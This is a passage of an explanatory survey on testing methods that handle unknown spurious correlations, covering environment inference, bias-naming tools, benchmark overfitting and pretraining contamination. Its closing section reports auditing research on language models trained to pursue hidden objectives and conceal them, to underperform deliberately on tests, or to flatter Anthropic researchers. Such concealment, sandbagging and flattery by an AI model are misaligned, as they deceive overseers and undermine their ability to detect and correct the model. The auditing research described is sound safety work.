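| Just Train Twice | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| LC | 31.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 94.6 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

Apart from uLA, almost every score is close to the share of familiar combinations, as one would expect from a model that recognises the combinations it has seen and fails on the others. Group DRO did no better even though it received every colour label. Reweighting can make a rare group count as much as a common one, but a group with no examples contributes nothing to the loss at any weight.

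uLA did much better. With two colours per shape, it must have recognised at least 39% of the images with unseen combinations, because the familiar ones could contribute no more than 33.3 points to its score. But this is not evidence that it identified the bias. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the gain to uLA's self-supervised pretraining. When they replaced uLA's inferred bias with the true colours and kept the pretraining, the results were very different, and they conclude that extracting the bias in this setting remains an open problem. Good features can therefore help a model handle new combinations even when the method has not worked out what the bias is.

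### Using information about where the data came from

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses an additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. Records of this kind are often available for free. A small network assigns the examples to environments using only Z, and the main model learns to predict the label. During training, ZIN adds a penalty to the main model's loss:

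penalty = Σ_k [ loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k ]

If a feature predicts the label differently in different environments, a classifier fitted to one environment will beat the shared classifier there, so the penalty rises. The small network is trained to assign examples to environments in the way that makes the penalty largest, while the main model is trained to reduce it by using stable features.

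Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the genuine features under two conditions, given some technical assumptions:

- Once the genuine features are known, Z reveals nothing more about the label.
- For every biased feature, some division of the data by Z changes how well that feature predicts the label.

They also show that both conditions are necessary. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign each example to an environment individually, using the example's label. It could put every image whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other, which would make shape, the genuine feature, look unstable. ZIN cannot do this if Z is, for instance, the date of a photograph.

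On the simulated data where EIIL fell to 16.8%, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). Lin and colleagues also tested it on three real datasets:

| Task | Variable Z | Worst result, ordinary training | Worst result, ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, trained on houses built by 1950 and tested on later ones | Year built | 0.670 (error) | 0.482 (error) |
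| Smiling in CelebA, where gender is the bias | Seven other annotations of the face | 47.6% | 67.3% |
| Land cover from satellite data, tested on Africa after training elsewhere | Latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 66.1% |

The choice of Z matters a lot. On CelebA, using a single annotation gave 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. On land cover, using climate measurements gave 62.5% accuracy on African data, less than the 64.8% that EIIL reached without any additional variable. Climate helps determine which plants grow in a place, so it gives direct information about the label and violates the first condition. One of the seven CelebA annotations, "high cheekbones", may also violate it, since smiling raises the cheeks. The user therefore needs to know something about how the data arose, although not what the bias is.

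*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even when the environments are recorded, identifying the biased features is statistically impossible if the environments are too similar. Each biased feature's relationship to the label has to differ between at least two environments. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in every environment, comparing them would give no reason to suspect colour.

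### Tools that name candidate biases

Several tools published in 2026 describe the suspected bias, and a person can then accept or reject the description. Besides the training data, these tools use models trained on other data, human judgement or an analysis of the classifier's errors.

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, uses a language model's knowledge of the task. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program, that seem common but not logically necessary for the task. UNMASK then checks whether each pattern predicts a label in one part of the data and whether that link holds in another. Ten patterns from MNLI passed both checks.

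A statistical link between a pattern and a label does not show that a classifier uses the pattern, so UNMASK also edits examples. A language model removes the pattern while trying to keep the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the label associated with the pattern, UNMASK flags the pattern as one the classifier relied on. When people checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

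The edits supply the information missing from the example of shape and colour. Someone who knows that the task is to read digits can recolour a digit without changing its correct label. Whether changing the colour or changing the shape would leave the label unchanged cannot be determined from the training data alone.

BERT relied on nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when that combination was present. None of the 13 sentiment patterns common enough to test passed this stage, which was expected because their words express the sentiment itself. Debiasing BERT with the verified MNLI patterns raised its HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. But the language model's training data probably included published work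 on MNLI's biases, so rediscovering them is only limited evidence that it can find new ones.

On CivilComments, the patterns covered six of the eight annotated demographic groups, all except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the verified patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity returned only insults in its top ten results.

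Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for biases in image search, where there may be no correct label at all. Their tool writes a caption for every image and extracts the objects and descriptions mentioned. It then compares how often each one appears among the top search results and in the whole collection. The added knowledge comes from the captioning model, which has its own biases. Let α be the chance that it mentions an item that is present, and β the chance that it mentions one that is absent. On average,

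observed difference = (α − β) · true difference

Suppose 60% of the top results but 40% of all images show a smile, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The captions will mention smiles for 52% of the top results and 38% of all images. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, but its direction is correct. The formula assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rates in both sets of images, which may not be true if it shares a bias with the search model.

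When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person", Asian women's share of one model's results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the collection. In a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such associations went in the same direction, which suggests that they come from the search models rather than from one set of photographs. The tool also picked out words such as "water" and "forest" from Waterbirds, but this shows only that it can name the backgrounds, not that it can link them to the type of bird. Parent and colleagues point out that frequencies do not show whether an association is harmful or relevant, so a person has to judge that.

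Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for biases in a classifier's mistakes on a separate set of labelled images. They break the classifier's internal features into "concepts", recurring patterns such as vegetation or feathers. For each misclassified image, they calculate how its features would have to change for the classifier to give the correct answer. If these changes usually add a concept to waterbirds that the classifier missed and remove it from landbirds that it called waterbirds, they treat the concept as a bias. They assume that the missed waterbirds already show genuine signs of being waterbirds, so they are probably missing the usual background.

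Suppressing these concepts, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%. On Waterbirds, an image-labelling model described the concepts with words such as "bamboo" and "sea". On CelebA, the concepts captured the shape and length of hair and were only weakly related to the annotated gender. The classifier's shortcut may therefore differ from the one labelled in the benchmark.

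Knowledge of the benchmark biases still influenced the settings. Vitry and colleagues chose the score above which a concept counts as a bias by comparing scores with the true backgrounds in Waterbirds and the true colours in a digit dataset, then reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA. The method also needs enough misclassified images. If the separate set of images contains the same bias as the training data, the classifier may make few errors on it, so finding the bias may require images collected under different conditions.

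## How well a withheld bias stands in for one nobody knows

Suppose a method weakens a model's reliance on word overlap, although word overlap was never specified as a bias to remove. Concluding that the method would also weaken an undiscovered bias requires two assumptions. The first is that no information about word overlap reached the method through training, tuning or design. Tuning and model selection can violate this assumption within a single study. The second is that undiscovered biases resemble word overlap in whatever the method depends on, such as being easy to learn. This assumption is harder to check, because nobody can examine a sample of undiscovered biases.

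### Whether the biases people notice are typical

Researchers build benchmarks from biases that somebody noticed, and strong biases are easier to notice. As a hypothetical example, suppose a field's datasets contain 50 strong biases and 50 weak ones, and researchers notice 80% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. They would know of 40 strong and 5 weak biases and miss 10 strong and 45 weak ones. A method that handles every strong bias and no weak one would succeed on 89% of the known biases but only 18% of the ones they missed. An unnoticed bias can also be strong, as the ImageNet watermark shows.

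Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, which also circulates as *Towards Real-world Debiasing*, compared benchmark biases with biases in data that nobody had arranged for the purpose. They measure a bias in two ways. The magnitude of a feature a is the divergence between the overall label distribution and the distribution among examples that have the feature:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) · log( P(y) / P(y | a) )

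The prevalence of bias in a dataset is the share of examples that have a feature whose magnitude exceeds some threshold. The magnitude is zero when the feature carries no information about the label. In the usual image benchmarks prevalence is 1, because every image has a biased feature, such as the land or water in every Waterbirds photo. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO, a photo collection in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores that correlate with race.

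Low prevalence is what one would expect when the biased feature is rare. Take two labels and a feature that is either present or absent. Let s be the share of examples that have the feature, ρ₊ the amount by which its presence raises the probability of one label, and ρ₋ the amount by which its absence raises the probability of the other. Then

ρ₋ = ρ₊ · s / (1 − s)

If 10% of examples have the feature and its presence raises the probability of a label from 50% to 90%, then in the other 90% of examples, its absence raises the probability of the other label only from 50% to about 54%.

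Complete word overlap in MNLI fits this pattern too. McCoy and colleagues found that 89% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments, but that these pairs make up only about 0.6% of the training data. Partial overlap is more common and also predicts the label. CelebA is an exception, because its correlation between heavy makeup and gender is about as strong and widespread as the biases in artificial benchmarks.

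This comparison can't show whether undiscovered biases resemble the benchmark ones, because the biases in COCO and COMPAS were also known. It does show that image benchmarks exaggerate even some known biases.

Kuang and colleagues tested how debiasing methods perform when the bias is weaker or rarer, using handwritten digits on ten background colours. Each colour is paired with a digit and appears with it 98% of the time under a strong bias and 50% of the time under a weak one. The DisEnt method builds on Learning from Failure (LfF) by separating an image's biased features from its genuine ones and recombining them across images.

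| Accuracy on balanced test data (%) | Strong bias, all ten colours | Strong bias, one colour | Weak bias, all ten colours | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| LfF | 64.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| DisEnt | 67.4 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| LfF, shapes destroyed for the biased network | 68.0 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| DisEnt, shapes destroyed for the biased network | 70.5 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 92.2 |

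Both methods helped only in the condition that resembles the standard benchmarks. With a strong bias in one colour, LfF lowered accuracy even on the anti-biased images, from 85.2% to 58.0%. When most images are neutral, LfF's biased network learns the digits from them instead of learning the colours. Its loss on neutral images is then low, so LfF gives them little weight, although the main network would learn shape from them.

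The weak condition is still more biased than COCO or COMPAS by the study's measure, since a colour that matches its digit half the time has a bias magnitude of about 0.37, above the 0.1 threshold. But the methods also did badly with no bias, so they would probably do badly at bias levels between none and the weak condition.

Someone who doesn't know whether a dataset is biased has to weigh LfF's gain of 11.2 points when a strong bias affects every colour against its loss of 23.9 points when there is none. If those were the only two possibilities, the chance of the strong bias would have to be above 68% for LfF to raise expected accuracy. But the loss varies between implementations. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that LfF lost only 2.7 points on unbiased digits.

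The remedy in the last two rows is to cut each image into patches and shuffle them before feeding them to the biased network. This destroys the digit's shape but leaves the colour. For LfF, the break-even chance falls from 68% to about 6%. The user needs to know which features the task depends on, but not what the bias is. For text, Kuang and colleagues shuffle the words, which leaves negation and word overlap intact. But a bias that depends on word order would disappear along with the meaning, so the biased network could not learn it.

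Results on less artificial data were mixed. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1%, and shuffling raised it further to 81.6%. On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%, and shuffling recovered only part of the loss. Liu and colleagues had reported a gain on MultiNLI, but their ordinary model scored only about 68%, compared with 76.4% here.

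Lee and colleagues found a similar problem by making anti-biased examples more common. Such examples made up at most 5% of the training data in the earlier studies they reviewed. When the share was 20%, LfF, DisEnt and a third method for unknown biases all scored below ordinary training on coloured digits, faces and Waterbirds. LfF's largest loss was on the faces, where it scored 83.6% and ordinary training scored 95.5%. On a set of human actions that correlate with places, the three methods matched ordinary training or beat it by about half a point. Lee and colleagues had used bias labels to choose every method's settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the losses.

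Benchmark biases may also be unusually easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues mark anti-biased examples with two deliberately biased networks, each trained only on examples it already classifies with confidence. When 99% of the training examples in a set of coloured digits were biased, 99.8% of the marked examples were truly anti-biased, and the networks found 89.3% of all the anti-biased examples. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the figures were 79.1% and 50.0% with the same share of biased examples. Results on coloured digits can therefore overstate how well a method detects bias in photographs of faces.

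### Years of reusing the same benchmarks

Researchers have used HANS, Waterbirds and CelebA for years, publishing and extending ideas that raised scores on them and dropping ideas that didn't. Debiasing methods may therefore become fitted to the biases in these datasets, even if every study follows the rules and withholds the bias labels.

Direct evidence of this effect is scarce. A good test would build a new copy of an old benchmark and check whether published methods do worse on it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) came close with Citybirds, a clone of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. It reports scores on both datasets for four methods, all of which did better on Citybirds. Group DRO, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% on Waterbirds and 89.5% on Citybirds. These results give no sign that the methods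 fit the specific images in Waterbirds. But Citybirds may be easier, and its bias is still in the background, so the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of bias.

Results transfer poorly between benchmarks that are less alike. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative one between Waterbirds and NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts. DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Such a reversal could come from over-tuning to Waterbirds or from a difference in what the two benchmarks measure.

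To separate benchmarks by what they measure, Bell and colleagues estimate how much of a task's difficulty comes from the bias:

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model) ]

K is high when reweighting, which gives small groups more weight in training, makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. It is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the bias is apparently not the main difficulty. Two good benchmarks with similar K should rank methods similarly. MultiNLI failed this test, but the failure is hard to interpret because K depends on the model, and MultiNLI used BERT while most of the other benchmarks used an image network.

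Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and pick the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their tests, this gave the best or equal best result on five of eight datasets. But K requires group labels, so practitioners can't compute it for a bias they haven't discovered. The best method differs between benchmarks, and without K they have no way to tell which benchmark to rely on.

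Common reporting practices can also leak information. Zhao and colleagues point out that recent studies of unknown bias report the best result among all training epochs because they have no unbiased validation set. On CelebA, LfF scored 84.4% at its best epoch, against 77.4% for ordinary training. At the last epoch, LfF scored 61.0% and ordinary training 71.0%. A user who cannot measure unbiased accuracy cannot identify the best epoch, and may get a model worse than an ordinarily trained one.

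### What a language model may already have read

Information about the withheld bias can also leak through pretraining. HANS and PAWS appeared in 2019, so pretraining on web text collected since then may include the test items or the many papers that describe the biases. Withholding the bias type during fine-tuning doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers still use both sets. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a mixture that included MNLI and QQP. In their method, the fine-tuned model identifies biased features, then rewrites training examples until each answer is about equally common for every value of each feature. For instance, if negation words usually go with negative film reviews, it adds negation to some positive reviews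 without changing their sentiment. The last two columns of the table are for two other datasets that cover the same tasks and were not used in training.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 62.2 | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama, debiased | 83.8 | 72.3 | 85.7 | 65.3 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 73.4 |
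| Gemma, debiased | 75.7 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 75.4 |

There is no sign in the scores that the models had memorised the test answers. BERT reached nearly 100% on HANS after training on similar sentences, while Llama, which has many times more parameters, stayed near 70%. But fine-tuning might have suppressed memorised answers, so low scores don't rule out contamination.

Here the language model searches for the biases, so it is more worrying if its training data described those biases than if it contained the answers. As with UNMASK, success on MNLI may only show that the model can reproduce published findings. The gains on SNLI and MRPC suggest that the rewriting helped beyond the two challenge sets, but these are also old public datasets, so the training data may have described their biases too.

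A newly invented bias would avoid the problem, because no pretrained model can have read about it. Varying Utama and colleagues' number code is an easy way to create one. But such codes are very easy to learn, which makes them less like the unknown biases they stand in for.

### Several hidden biases and unfamiliar data

A method that has learned to handle one kind of bias is less likely to succeed by luck if the experiment hides several. Biased MNIST hides seven variables. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, used just two, which makes it easier to see what each method did. Their images show a digit on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right. In training, the left colour matches the digit 99% of the time and the right colour 95%.

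Their own method, DebiAN, alternates between training two networks, a "discoverer" and a classifier. The discoverer splits the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's average confidence in the correct label differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then gives more weight to the group it does worse on. Because the split depends on the classifier's current behaviour, the discoverer can move on to a second bias once the classifier relies less on the first. Zhao and colleagues later tested their method on the same data.

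| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | LfF | DebiAN | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours match the digit | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Only the left colour matches | 97.1 | 4.7 | 95.6 | 89.7 |
| Only the right colour matches | 27.5 | 98.6 | 76.5 | 96.1 |
| Neither colour matches | 5.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Mean | 57.4 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.5 |

LfF shifted the model's reliance from the left colour to the right one. Its biased network identified examples with a misleading left colour perfectly, but did no better than chance on those with a misleading right colour. A test that varied only the left colour would have made LfF look like a complete success. The other two methods have much better averages but still fail on at least three quarters of the images where neither colour helps. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language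 models, lists coexisting shortcuts as an open problem that becomes harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

Testing on a different dataset removes the need to choose a bias. Li and colleagues trained scene classifiers on Places, a large photo collection, and tested them on ten matching categories in another collection, LSUN. Ordinary training scored 79.3%, DebiAN 80.0% and LfF 71.1%. In the same study, though, LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0% on a test of action recognition with a known place bias. A method that helps with a known bias can therefore lower accuracy elsewhere. DebiAN's gain of 0.7 points is small, and as with Utama and colleagues' transfer tests, the scores don't show which biases changed.

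The discoverer suggested some biases that nobody had labelled in Places. It separated bedrooms by bed size and restaurants by whether they were outdoors, and the ordinary classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants. This is closer to finding an unknown bias than any score on Waterbirds, but a person still had to work out what distinguished the groups.

### Planting a flaw for somebody else to find

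A flaw is easiest to keep secret when the people who know about it are not the ones looking for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers planted artificial signals, such as a text tag or a blurred background, in the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if, when they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes, it moved more than 85% of them to the class trained with the signal.

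Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use. Each explanation highlighted influential pixels, listed influential training images, or measured how much the model depended on a named concept, such as stripes. The researchers told a random half of the groups about possible spurious signals.

No explanation helped uninformed participants detect the flaw. Among informed participants, only the concept method worked, and only for visible signals. In several earlier demonstrations that made such tools look effective, the tester already knew what to look for. Someone who doesn't know the signal will mostly inspect ordinary images that lack it, and on those images a flawed model's explanations can resemble a sound model's. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation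 methods may detect unknown signals.

Similar experiments now use language models with hidden behaviours. These behaviours are trained habits, such as favouring one country's interests, rather than dataset biases, but the experiments also test whether someone can find an undisclosed flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. In another 2025 experiment, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

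People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. A language model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

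With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than in conversation format. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models taught from documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models taught from conversations with the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a tool that finds a planted flaw may miss the same flaw when it arises in another way.

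Sheshadri and colleagues also separated tool development from testing, but only partly. They refined their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours and included those six in the overall averages. One of the other eight behaviours provides cleaner evidence. Models with this behaviour give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through conversation. When it used a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as a showcase, so it is not typical.

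Even these experiments are easier than the real problem in some respects. The agent knows its target has a hidden behaviour, while a practitioner doesn't know whether there is one. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may also leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually from ordinary data.

Debiasing researchers could divide the work in the same way. One team would add an undisclosed bias to a training set, and other teams would submit models trained on it. The challenge set would stay hidden until the end, so the other teams could not tune their models to the bias. Using a newly invented bias would also rule out contamination from pretraining. The planted bias might still not resemble one that nobody knows, because the first team can only plant biases it can imagine.

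Newly discovered biases would help test how well a withheld bias stands in for an unknown one. Researchers could fix a method's code and settings now, then score it whenever someone reports a new bias in a dataset already in use. The sample of biases would grow slowly and would still favour those that people can notice.
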